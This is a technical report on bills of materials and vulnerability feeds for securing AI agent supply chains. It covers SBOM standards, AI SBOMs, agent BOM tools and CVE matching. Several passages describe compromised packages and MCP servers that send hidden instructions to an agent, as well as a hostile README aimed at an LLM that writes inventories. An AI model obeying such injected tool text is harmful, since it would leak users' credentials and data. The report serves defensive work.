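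Scanners either ignore library copies bundled in Python packages or misjudge them. Linux distributions often repair an old version of a library without changing its main version number, so a scanner that checks only that number reports flaws that Red Hat has already fixed. An ordinary hash can't match a copy to its original, because the packaging tool rewrites part of the library file when it makes the copy. Alexopoulos and colleagues hashed only the parts that the tool leaves unchanged and compared them with files from old Linux packages. For the remaining libraries, they used a method that reads version numbers from the files. Together, the two methods identified the origin of 216 of 217 files in a test. When they traced ten known flaws through PyPI, they found 39 packages that bundled a vulnerable library. Maintainers have fixed 54 of the problems they reported.

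Malware can also leave files that belong to no package. The campaign that Island found on PyPI planted a startup hook that remained after the user uninstalled the package. A generator that reads the list of installed packages would miss the hook.

### The 2026 minimum elements

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations in 14 countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which sets out what every SBOM should contain. It replaces the guidance that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration issued in 2021 and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. It advises organisations to request and produce SBOMs that meet the new list, but creates no legal duty.

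Four of the changes matter most for poisoned components:

- **Hashes.** Each entry should have a hash of the component's executable file and name the algorithm that produced it. An author who cannot get the file should mark the hash as unknown.
- **Signature.** The author should sign the SBOM digitally, so that the recipient can check who made it and whether anyone has changed it since.
- **Generation context.** The SBOM should state whether the author made it before, during or after the build. A reader can then tell a list of requirements from a list of installed files.
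- **Coverage.** The list should include every component, with all transitive dependencies. The 2021 guidance asked only for top-level dependencies.

The SBOM should also name the generator and its version. A reader could then spot an SBOM that someone produced with the poisoned Trivy 0.69.4, since Trivy makes SBOMs as well as scanning for flaws. (Reichmann and colleagues tested 0.69.3, the release before it.)

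SBOM authors must distinguish between information they don't know and information they are withholding. CISA suggests listing copied code as if it were a separate fork of the original project. This depends on a developer remembering where the code came from, because none of the SBOM generators Reichmann and colleagues tested could find copied code.

A signed SBOM can still be inaccurate, and CISA's minimum elements do not include accuracy checks. Yet CISA expects recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. For Python projects without lockfiles, that conclusion would often be wrong, because the best generator in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test missed a third of the packages. CISA writes that technology has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data. Quality may well have improved since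 then, but Wang and colleagues found that agreement did not improve significantly from October 2024 to October 2025.

Many SBOMs do not meet even the older 2021 requirements. Bhuiyan and colleagues checked the SBOMs that GitHub exports for popular projects in ten programming languages, and none fully met those requirements because they did not name the supplier.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to provide an SBOM in their technical documentation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the requirement will cover products placed on the market before that date only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

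The Act requires less than CISA recommends. An SBOM must use a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies, so one that listed the example agent's framework but omitted litellm could meet that minimum.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). This includes products already on the market (Mondaq, *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (Woollacott, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A manufacturer that has to search its products by hand for an affected component will struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline, so the reporting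 rules give companies a reason to keep SBOMs before the law requires them.

The Act leaves out many parts of an agent. The example company uses its agent but does not sell it, so it would probably not count as a manufacturer. National Law Review's *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and Software* lists downloadable tools and development kits among the products covered, but says pure cloud services generally fall outside. A company that sells an MCP server for customers to download would probably need an SBOM, while one that offers the same server only over the internet might not. An SBOM would be most useful for the remote server, because customers cannot inspect its code.

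Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that the European standards that manufacturers need to self-assess certain important products are not yet available, so companies must also prepare without some of the technical detail.

### Finding a malicious release afterwards

An SBOM helps a company find out afterwards whether a malicious release affected it, but does not prevent the release from being installed. On 24 March, pip would have installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, and the generator would have listed it like any other package.

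The example company replaces its container every night, so by 25 March the agent would probably have been running a clean version of LiteLLM, and a check of the live container would have found nothing. A stored SBOM of the previous night's image would still list 1.82.8, and the company would know to replace the model key and the mailbox token. This works only if the company keeps one SBOM for each build, as CISA recommends, and makes it from the installed packages, because a list of requirements would look the same for both nights.

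The version number was enough to identify the compromised LiteLLM releases because the attackers published them as new versions. In the Trivy attack they moved existing tags to malicious code, so an SBOM that recorded only the tag of `trivy-action` would have had the same entry before and during the attack. To show the difference, it would need the commit hash, or the digest for a container image.

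An SBOM may omit build tools. `trivy-action` runs in the pipeline and never becomes part of the finished image, so a company that lists only the image's contents could miss the component that stole its publishing token. GitHub's SBOM export includes the Actions a project uses, but a company that builds elsewhere would need a separate list for its build machines.

Users also cannot rely entirely on an SBOM from the supplier. In October 2026 the attacker controlled LiteLLM's release pipeline and could have published a false SBOM with a valid signature. A company that makes its own list from the files it installed does not have to trust the supplier's. That list would have contained LiteLLM 1.107.0, but the company would have had no reason to act on the entry until someone identified the release as malicious. After the March attack, PyPI pointed users to the advisory PYSEC-2026-2 for LiteLLM,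 and companies with stored SBOMs could then check them against it.

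## Bills of materials for AI systems

Even an accurate SBOM of the example agent would leave out much of what determines its behaviour. SBOM generators look for installed packages, and several of the agent's parts are not packages. The model runs on its provider's computers and the public-holiday server on its operator's, so a generator finds no file for either. The agent's standing instructions and the refund skill are text that no package manager installed. Tool descriptions arrive only when the agent connects to its MCP servers. If the company ran a downloadable model on its own hardware, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) would be a file, but an ordinary SBOM has no field for the training data.

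An AI SBOM, or AIBOM, extends the list to models, datasets and other parts of this kind.

### The G7 guidance

On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for an AI SBOM. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorted 50 elements into seven clusters that supplement the fields of an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Use in investigating a poisoned agent |
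|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, with which tool and at which stage; a signature | Tells whether the list describes the build that the attack reached |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components and version; data flows, including outside services | Identifies services that could have received the agent's data |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash of the weights, parent model | Exposes replaced weights; traces models derived from a poisoned one |
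| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity, licence, processing | Traces a poisoned dataset; shows whether exposed data was personal |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Frameworks, libraries and other supporting software; a link to a hardware list | Reveals a malicious package such as LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, prompt-injection filters, certifications, vulnerability links | Shows which defences the attack got past |
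| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, uptime, latency, request volume | Gives at most a baseline for spotting unusual traffic |

For an agent, the most useful addition is probably the data-flow element, because it covers the interfaces of outside services such as the holiday server. However, the element accepts a link, a reference or a description, so one company might supply a machine-searchable list of addresses and another a link to a diagram.

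None of the 50 elements is specifically for prompts, tool descriptions, MCP servers or skills. A company could list an MCP server under "other software tools and components", but the guidance doesn't cover the text that the server sends to the model. The working group considered an element for the system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging how much damage a compromised agent could do. The group left the element out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently.

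The guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* suggests that buyers use the elements as a list of demands when choosing a supplier. The working group warns that an AI SBOM is "not sufficient" to secure the supply chain, and that companies need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

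### Friedman's objection

Allan Friedman led CISA's SBOM work from 2021 to 2025. He liked much of the guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, but called many of its clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, he also objected to the guidance's title, arguing that optional elements are not a minimum.

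*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that without an agreed core of fields, companies may collect expensive data of little use or put off collecting any. The 2021 US guidance on ordinary SBOMs listed only the fields judged necessary, while the G7 list, which the paper counts as 48 fields, includes open-ended entries such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties". Two companies could fill these in honestly and still produce entries that no program could compare.

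Friedman and Leiserson's starting list has nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model, including name, version, licence, supplier and a hash or equivalent. They hold back five more, among them a dataset's country of origin and processing history, because these are too hard to record consistently. They also expect gaps in the basic fields, since many suppliers of the largest commercial models treat training data as a trade secret, and want the list to mark such information as a "known unknown" instead of leaving it out.

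The G7 agencies do not seem to have answered Friedman directly, though they describe the examples in their guidance as illustrative and its list as open to refinement. Dmitry Raidman, who has built an AIBOM generator, told CyberScoop that the guidance covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed and provides a baseline where none existed. That doesn't answer the objection, because a baseline is useful only if everyone fills in its fields the same way. The objection matters less to someone tracing a poisoned component, because both lists include the fields they need most, which are the version, supplier and hash.

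### Models and datasets in SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, consists of modules called profiles, including one for AI models and one for datasets. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write these two profiles, report that the working group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The AI profile has 20 fields, five required, and covers a model's architecture, training, limitations and risks. The Dataset profile has 18, six required, and covers origin, collection, intended use and sensitive data. The two add up to 38, presumably because some fields belong to both. The group required few fields so that real projects could comply. SPDX describes models and datasets in the same document as ordinary packages.

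CycloneDX represents a model as a component of type `machine-learning-model` and a dataset as a component of type `data`, according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the SBOM checker sbomqs. The model's entry can include a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, training and known limits.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither format lets a recipient check that a set of weights came from the listed data and code. It proposes putting a signed hash on each dataset, training program, configuration and weights file, and linking them. If someone replaces the weights after training, the hash no longer matches. The designers evaluated the scheme themselves by comparing features across four use cases. Part of the comparison looks out of date, because it lists SPDX as having no special structure for datasets, and the SPDX Dataset profile provides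 one. Signed hashes cannot help if an attacker poisoned the dataset before anyone signed it, or controls the signing system.

### Three generators

Given the name of a model on Hugging Face, a public registry for models and datasets, the OWASP AIBOM Generator collects the metadata, model card, licence and configuration from the model's repository and writes a CycloneDX file. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. On the generator's own completeness scale of 0 to 100, the files averaged 54.3 and none scored above 68.7.

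The required fields were always complete, but these are mostly items the generator can supply, such as a format version and a serial number. Model-card fields averaged 19.5 per cent. About 73 per cent of files had a licence and 39 per cent named a dataset, but only 211 files had a description with real content. Publishers would have to fill most of these gaps by writing better documentation. Other gaps may come from the generator, since the fields for autonomy and standards compliance were empty in every file. The score measures only whether a field has an entry, so an attacker who uploads a backdoored model could write a model card that scores well.

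AIGen (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) is for organisations that train their own models. It takes settings and test results from MLflow, a platform that records training runs. Dataset details come from Kaggle, and model details, such as licences, come from Hugging Face. A language model reads the training scripts and documentation and writes the descriptive fields, such as the model's limitations. When a required field is missing, AIGen logs the gap for a person to fill and carries on.

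Pepe and colleagues tried AIGen on eight open-source projects after adding MLflow to them. They rated 59 per cent of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and 32 per cent as good. Settings and test results were consistently right, but the language model sometimes invented details, and describing limitations often required knowledge that was in none of the files. The ratings measure how well AIGen filled in the fields, not whether it missed a component. The evaluation also used ordinary projects and did not test prompt injection, which a hostile README could aim at the model that writes the inventory.

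Neither generator would help the example company much, because the company rents its model and trains nothing. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) generates a bill of materials for the agent itself. It reads Python source code written for any of five frameworks and identifies the agents the program defines and the models, prompts, tools, MCP servers, skills and memory each one uses. It also records rules such as "ask a person before sending email". Developers don't have to fill in a form, but someone has to update AgentFlow's descriptions of the frameworks as they change. It is also less reliable on agents with a custom structure, and it does not cover finished products such as Claude Code.

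On a sample of 100 real projects, AgentFlow analysed 98 and listed 2,295 components with 1,008 links between them. Cisco's AI BOM tool found 141 components and 22 links. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and packages, but no agents, prompts or tools. The comparison gives no error rates, so the longer lists may not be more accurate. A separate test provides some evidence of accuracy. AgentFlow used the same analysis to look for prompts that could influence dangerous tool calls, and 73 of 100 reports checked by hand were right. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow assumed. AgentFlow also missed 9 risks among 100 agents it had passed, partly because some programs choose their tools while running.

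AgentFlow takes about 14 seconds on a typical project, so the example company could run it with every nightly build if AgentFlow supported the company's framework. The result would show the holiday server's address and which agent may call it, because both are in the code, but not the server's tool descriptions.

### Recording MCP servers and skills

Several research proposals go further than the G7 elements. Chu's survey outlines an Agent Bill of Materials that contains a hash of the system prompt, taken when the agent loads it, and each tool's hash, version and permissions. CycloneDX has equivalents for tool names and versions, but in Chu's comparison none for the prompt hash or the permissions. The Semantic MCP-BOM in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) also stores each tool's description and input schema, and marks parameters that could do harm. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) focuses on what a deployed agent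 is authorised to do, which matters when a company must decide which credentials to replace.

Chu overstates the case in writing that attacks like `postmark-mcp` are "structurally undetectable" without such a record. An ordinary SBOM of the running container could have listed version 1.0.16 of the package. In Chu's format, the tool's hash would have changed if it covered the program's code, but that hash also changes with every harmless release. Someone would still have had to compare the two versions and notice the added line.

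*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a CycloneDX-compatible list of each skill's name, version, content hash, declared permissions and dependencies. The tool that generates the list has to compute the hash itself. The hash would have exposed the malicious change to the copied Paperclip skills on skills.sh, provided it covered the whole folder and not only `SKILL.md`. It would not expose changes to the instructions or product lists that some skills fetch from a server each time they run.

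A generator also has to find the skills. According to *@skills* (2026), one popular installer supports 75 agents, which together look for skills in 54 project folders. Claude Code also packs skills inside plugins, while the Codex app lists skills and plugins side by side. If a generator checks the wrong folder, it reports no skills, and readers can't tell that report from one for a project that has none.

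### The example agent's list

The table below applies these formats to the example agent, assuming that the standard SBOM comes from the finished image. The third column combines the G7 elements with the research formats, so no existing list would contain everything in it.

| Component | Standard SBOM | AI SBOM adds | Neither records reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Nothing | Name, producer, version, documentation | Whether the provider runs the same weights today |
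| The model's training data | Nothing | Origin and licence, if the provider discloses them | Data that the provider keeps secret |
| System prompt | Nothing | Hash and author | Text that the program adds while running |
| Base image, framework and litellm | Names, versions, hashes | Which agent uses them | Code that malware downloads later |
| Email MCP server | Nothing | Name, permissions, tool descriptions | The version that `npx` fetched this morning |
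| Holiday server | Nothing | Address, data flow, last recorded descriptions | Today's description; the operator's code |
| Refund skill | Nothing | Content hash, declared permissions | Anything the skill tells the agent to fetch |
| Customer orders | Nothing | Sensitivity, if listed as a dataset | The folder's contents on a given day |

An AI SBOM also depends on an ordinary SBOM. Friedman and Leiserson want an AI SBOM to include a full software list, including the programs that connect an agent to its tools.

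### Inventories made at run time

Most of the last column concerns things the agent loads while running. Critics argue that this makes any inventory inherently incomplete. An inventory lists what a builder put into the system, but a running agent also consults outside data, calls tools that others can change, and may start further agents that disappear when their task ends. Friedman and Leiserson conclude that an AIBOM can't fully capture a system's state at a particular moment, and Raidman criticised the G7 guidance on the same point. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) attributes the problem to the sources existing frameworks use, which are almost entirely manifests, build settings and source code.

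The argument holds for lists made before the agent starts, but a program can also make the list while the agent runs. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX with small programs that list the installed packages before a job, intercept imports and model loading during it, and hash the outputs afterwards. They tested this in a simulated environment for research on sensitive data, using a model that predicts cancer outcomes. They report that 98.7 per cent of results were reproducible and that 96.2 per cent of vulnerability matches were correct. These figures are weak evidence about agents, because a fixed analysis job is much more predictable than an agent that chooses its own tools.

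The inventory programs are also written in Python and run in the same container as the job. Like `pip freeze`, they would trigger any malicious startup hook, and malware with the same permissions could alter the inventory. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a related system that monitors changes in the running environment. That system would also be safer outside the container.

The email server's gap is the easiest to close. `npx` saves the package to disk before running it, so a script could record the version and hash at every start, though pinning the version would be simpler.

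Tool descriptions are harder to list in advance but easy to record. The client passes them to the model, so it could save every tool list it receives with a timestamp. A hash would show that a description had changed, but an investigator would need the full text to see what the model had received. If the client saved only the first list of each session, any changes the server made later in the session would go unrecorded. Saving tool responses as well would record any instructions hidden in them, but it would also put customers' messages in the log, making it a target for theft.

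No client can record the code that the holiday server's operator runs, or the weights behind a hosted model. For models, Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying a model's name to a specific version of its service. A customer can check the certificate but has to trust that the provider's claim is true. Such a certificate would not protect against a malicious MCP server, because its operator would sign false claims.

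The *Survey* also proposes comparing the declared list with what the system loads and raising an alarm when they differ. This would suit an agent with fixed versions. The example agent fetches the newest litellm every night and the newest email server at every start, so it would set off alarms on many days without an attack.

A log of tool lists can show which sessions to investigate, although it does not stop the first poisoned session. If the holiday server's operator added a malicious instruction on a Tuesday and removed it on Thursday, every nightly SBOM that week would list the same server address or omit the server. The saved tool lists would show which sessions had received the instruction, and the company could check who received the emails sent in those sessions.

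## Matching dependency lists against CVE feeds

A dependency scanner checks each name and version in an SBOM against databases of known flaws, called feeds. A list that passes on Monday can fail on Friday, even if the software has not changed, because researchers keep adding records. Two scanners can also disagree about the same list on the same day if they read different feeds or recognise components differently.

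### How a record reaches a scanner

Most records begin in the CVE Program, which the non-profit MITRE runs, largely with US government money. The program authorises other organisations, including software vendors, security companies and GitHub, to assign CVE numbers. In June 2025 the security company JFrog reserved CVE-2025-6514 for a flaw in the npm package `mcp-remote`. JFrog describes the package as a proxy that connects agent programs that support only local MCP servers to remote ones. A malicious server could reply with a crafted web address that made `mcp-remote` run the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

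MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected and rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10. JFrog published the record on 9 July 2025 at 12:41 UTC, and CISA added an assessment 24 minutes later, noting no exploitation at that point.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had a copy by 13:15. The NVD, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes in every published CVE and enriches some of them. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, enrichment adds a severity score, a weakness category, labels for the reference links and CPE data, which identify the affected products. GitHub published its own advisory at 15:30 and finished reviewing it at 18:08, as the timestamps in GCVE's *GHSA-6XPM-GGF7-WC3P* (2025) show.

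GitHub's advisories identify a package by its name in a registry. The Python advisory database does the same for PyPI, using IDs that begin with PYSEC. OSV, the public database that also records malicious packages, combines these and other sources in a common format. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists two dozen package registries, operating systems and other software collections that the combined data covers.

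The copies of a record can differ in ways that matter to a scanner. Four feeds describe the `mcp-remote` flaw as follows.

| Feed | How it identifies the package | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | npm's address and the name `mcp-remote` | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 |
| NVD | Copy of the CVE record's data, with no CPE | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 |
| GitHub's advisory | npm and the name `mcp-remote` | From 0.0.5, before 0.1.16 |
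| OSV's conversion of the CVE record | A Git repository, with no package name | All commits between two points |

The NVD copy appears in GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a page that collects several feeds' data on the flaw. The conversion in OSV's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) points to what is probably a fork, under the account `punkpeye`, instead of the maintainer's repository under `geelen`. Someone who searches OSV for the npm package will still find the flaw, but only through GitHub's advisory.

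Feeds can also publish the same flaw weeks apart. In spring 2026 LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in its AI Gateway that let anyone who could reach the gateway read its database, including stored credentials. GitHub's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), dates from 24 April. The NVD received the CVE on 8 May, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited the same day. The Python advisory database published its record on 29 June. A scanner that read only the Python database would have missed the flaw for 52 days after CISA's warning.

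### The matching procedure

Chang and Cox (2023), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, define the format that OSV uses and give pseudocode for deciding whether a version is affected. With the preparation a scanner needs, matching takes five steps:

1. Normalise the name. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and dots alike, so `LiteLLM` becomes `litellm`. On npm the scanner must keep the scope, such as `@postman/`, because it is part of the name.
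2. Find every advisory for that name in that registry. Chang and Cox give the example of `zlib`, which is one package on npm and a different one on PyPI.
3. Order the versions by the registry's own rules. These compare each number as a number, so 1.82.10 follows 1.82.9. Sorting them as text would reverse the two.
4. Test each affected range. The scanner starts by assuming that the version is unaffected and goes through the range's events from the lowest version to the highest. An "introduced" event changes the answer to affected if the version is equal or higher. A "fixed" event changes it back if the version is equal or higher, and a "last affected" event changes it back only if the version is higher. A version also counts as affected if the record lists it individually.
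5. Report the match, with the severity and the first fixed version if the record has them. Records that name each other as aliases describe the same problem, so the scanner should merge them.

A CVE record gives each version range as a lower version and an upper limit. It also has a field for the numbering system. According to Package-URL's *vers*, this field determines how to compare the versions. The `mcp-remote` record uses semantic versioning (SemVer), a common standard for three-part version numbers.

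### Three versions of litellm

The Python advisory database recorded LiteLLM's malicious March releases as PYSEC-2026-2. The entry, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), lists one affected range, with 1.82.7 as the introduced version and 1.82.8 as the last affected version.

Version 1.82.6 is lower than 1.82.7, so both events leave it unaffected. Version 1.82.8 is higher than 1.82.7, so the first event marks it affected, and it stays affected after the second because it is the last affected version. The first event also marks 1.83.0 affected, but the second marks it unaffected again because it is higher than 1.82.8. The record also lists 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 individually, and checking against that list gives the same three results.

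Versions 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 therefore contain no known malware, but a scanner checks every record for the package, including two that cover ordinary vulnerabilities. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) covers the gateway flaw, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* covers a separate one, CVE-2026-35029.

| Record | Affected versions | 1.82.6 | 1.82.8 | 1.83.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
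| PYSEC-2026-2 (malware) | 1.82.7 to 1.82.8 | No | Yes | No |
| PYSEC-2026-391 (gateway flaw) | From 1.81.16, before 1.83.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PYSEC-2026-2597 (CVE-2026-35029) | Before 1.83.0 | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that went back to 1.82.6 after the March attack removed the malware but still had two flaws to fix later. Version 1.83.0 is the best of the three, but it has the flaw that attackers had begun to exploit by May. None of the three records lists 1.83.7 as affected.

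The gateway record also shows why step 4 needs both tests. Version 1.82.8 is inside the range, but the record's list of individual versions skips from 1.82.6 to 1.83.0. Someone probably generated the list from the releases left on PyPI after it removed the malicious ones. A scanner that checked only the list would miss the gateway flaw in 1.82.8.

Version labels can also cause false alarms. For the gateway flaw, LiteLLM recommended upgrading to `v1.83.10-stable`. A scanner that sorts versions as text would place 1.83.10 before 1.83.7 and report the recommended release as vulnerable. Under SemVer, a suffix after a hyphen marks a pre-release, which comes before the release itself. A scanner that applied SemVer to the tag `v1.83.7-stable` would therefore place it just below 1.83.7 and wrongly flag it.

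### One version of mcp-remote

The example agent's public-holiday server is remote, so the agent would need `mcp-remote` if its framework could start only local MCP servers. Suppose it has version 0.1.15. GitHub's range starts at 0.0.5 and the fix came in 0.1.16, so 0.1.15 is affected. The CVE record gives the same result because its range ends at 0.1.15 inclusive. Version 0.1.16 is outside both ranges.

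GitHub's range and the CVE record's range differ only for versions between 0.1.15 and 0.1.16, such as a pre-release labelled 0.1.16-beta, which only GitHub's range would include. Chang and Cox recommend stating the fixed version where possible because it identifies exactly where the fix is.

Sorting versions as text is more dangerous with an older version such as 0.1.9, which is affected because 9 is less than 16. A scanner that did this would place 0.1.9 after 0.1.16 and treat a critical flaw as fixed.

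This arithmetic doesn't help if the component is missing from the list, which would happen if the company launched `mcp-remote` with `npx`, as it does its email server. The operator of the holiday server could then attack the container through a flaw that doesn't appear in the company's reports.

### purl and CPE

Scanners identify components mainly by two naming schemes. A purl (package URL) gives the registry, name and version, as in `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6`. A CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) name gives the vendor, product and version, as in `cpe:2.3:a:litellm:litellm:1.82.6:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`, where `a` stands for application and the asterisks are optional fields left open. CPE also covers hardware and operating systems, which have no package registry.

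An SBOM generator can build a purl from the registry name that the package manager recorded at installation. OSV accepts a query by purl or by name and registry. The vendor field in a CPE name usually has no such source, so the generator has to guess. For the gateway flaw, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* reproduces CISA's entry, which lists the vendor as BerriAI, while Secably's *CVE-2026-42208* lists it as litellm. If the generator picks one and the feed uses the other, the scanner misses the flaw and reports no error.

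CPE matching can also raise false alarms because a CPE name doesn't have to include a registry. If a scanner compares only product names, it could match a flaw in the `zlib` compression library to an unrelated npm package called `zlib`. The optional target platform field can distinguish the two if both the CVE entry and the scanner fill it in.

Matching by purl fails when the same code is packaged under another name. The Linux distribution Minimos, for example, ships LiteLLM as `litellm-1.83`. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting litellm-1.83 package, versions &lt;1.83.10-r0* (2026) warns that the upstream version numbers in the CVE description don't apply to the Minimos package, which is fixed in 1.83.10-r0. A scanner that knew only the PyPI name would miss this package unless it also read the Python metadata inside. Code that a developer copied into a project has no purl, and a library bundled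 inside a Python package often has only the purl of that package.

Matching by purl can also produce false alarms. If a Linux distribution patched litellm 1.83.5 without changing the version number, a scanner reading the Python metadata would find `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.83.5` and report a flaw that was no longer there.

For an agent built mostly from PyPI and npm packages, purl matching is the better default. CPE remains useful for the operating system and commercial products.

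### When scanners disagree

Kapelinski and colleagues ran three vulnerability scanners on Docker Hub images and found that the results overlapped by only 2.7 per cent. This doesn't show which scanner was right, because a scanner can lower the overlap as much by reporting thousands of doubtful matches as by missing thousands of real flaws.

Scanners disagree partly because SBOM generators seldom agree, so scanners that make their own lists often look up different components before any matching begins. When every scanner uses the same SBOM, any remaining differences must come from feeds, names or version comparison.

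Records for the same CVE can list different affected versions. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* lists 1.83.7 as both affected and fixed, while the GitHub, NVD and Python records all end the affected range before 1.83.7. A scanner that copied AhnLab's wording would flag the fixed release as vulnerable and recommend upgrading to the same version.

A missing match is harder to notice than a false one. For `mcp-remote` 0.1.15, a scanner that reads GitHub's advisories reports a critical flaw, while one that relies on NVD's CPE data reports nothing. A user who runs only the second has no reason to look further. Running two scanners with different feeds is an easy way to catch missing matches, but someone still has to open the original record when only one scanner reports a flaw.

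### NVD's change of 15 April 2026

Until April 2026 the NVD aimed to enrich every CVE. NIST ended that policy on 15 April because submissions had risen 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). In the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on 15 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

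Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* gives the three groups that NIST now puts first:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, container environments, web browsers and identity systems

The NVD still lists every other CVE but labels it "Not Scheduled". It gave the same label to the whole backlog of CVEs it had published before 1 March 2026. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE had supplied one. NIST admits that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large potential impact, and anyone can ask by email for a particular CVE to be enriched.

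Few agent components fall into any of the three groups. The operating system in the example agent's base image probably does. An agent framework or an MCP server usually doesn't, unless a federal agency uses it or attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it. Libraries count as critical software only when software on the list depends on them.

NVD treated the two worked examples differently. LiteLLM's gateway flaw was in CISA's catalogue on the day it reached the NVD. Its NVD page, *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, shows labelled references and GitHub's severity score of 9.3, but no score from NIST. The `mcp-remote` flaw has no CPE, and its status is "Deferred", the name NVD's data service uses for "Not Scheduled".

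A scanner that finds flaws only through NVD's CPE data cannot match an unenriched CVE. It looks up the component's CPE name in the database, finds no match for `mcp-remote`, and returns the same clean result as for a package with no known flaws. The missing information is often available elsewhere. JFrog had put the npm package name and version range in the CVE record itself, so a scanner that reads those fields, or GitHub's advisories, does not need NVD's analysts.

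The number of CVEs has since exceeded the forecasts. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) raised its forecast for 2026 from about 50,000 in February to about 66,000 by June, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The total had passed 67,000 by 18 September, according to Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU, which tracks the records, had 97,664 the next morning, so the date the total passed 100,000 depends on the source.

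Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. According to Help Net Security, some of it also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old flaws. If NIST enriched CVEs at its 2025 pace and spent no time on older ones, it would cover at most about 42 per cent of VulnCheck's November total.

The quality of the records now depends more on the organisations that write them. In September, CISA proposed a framework for improving that quality, but Mascellino found no targets or deadlines in it. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, and *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes in response.

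### Deciding what to fix first

Most scanners sort their findings by severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score measures how bad a successful attack would be and how easily someone could carry it out, but not whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

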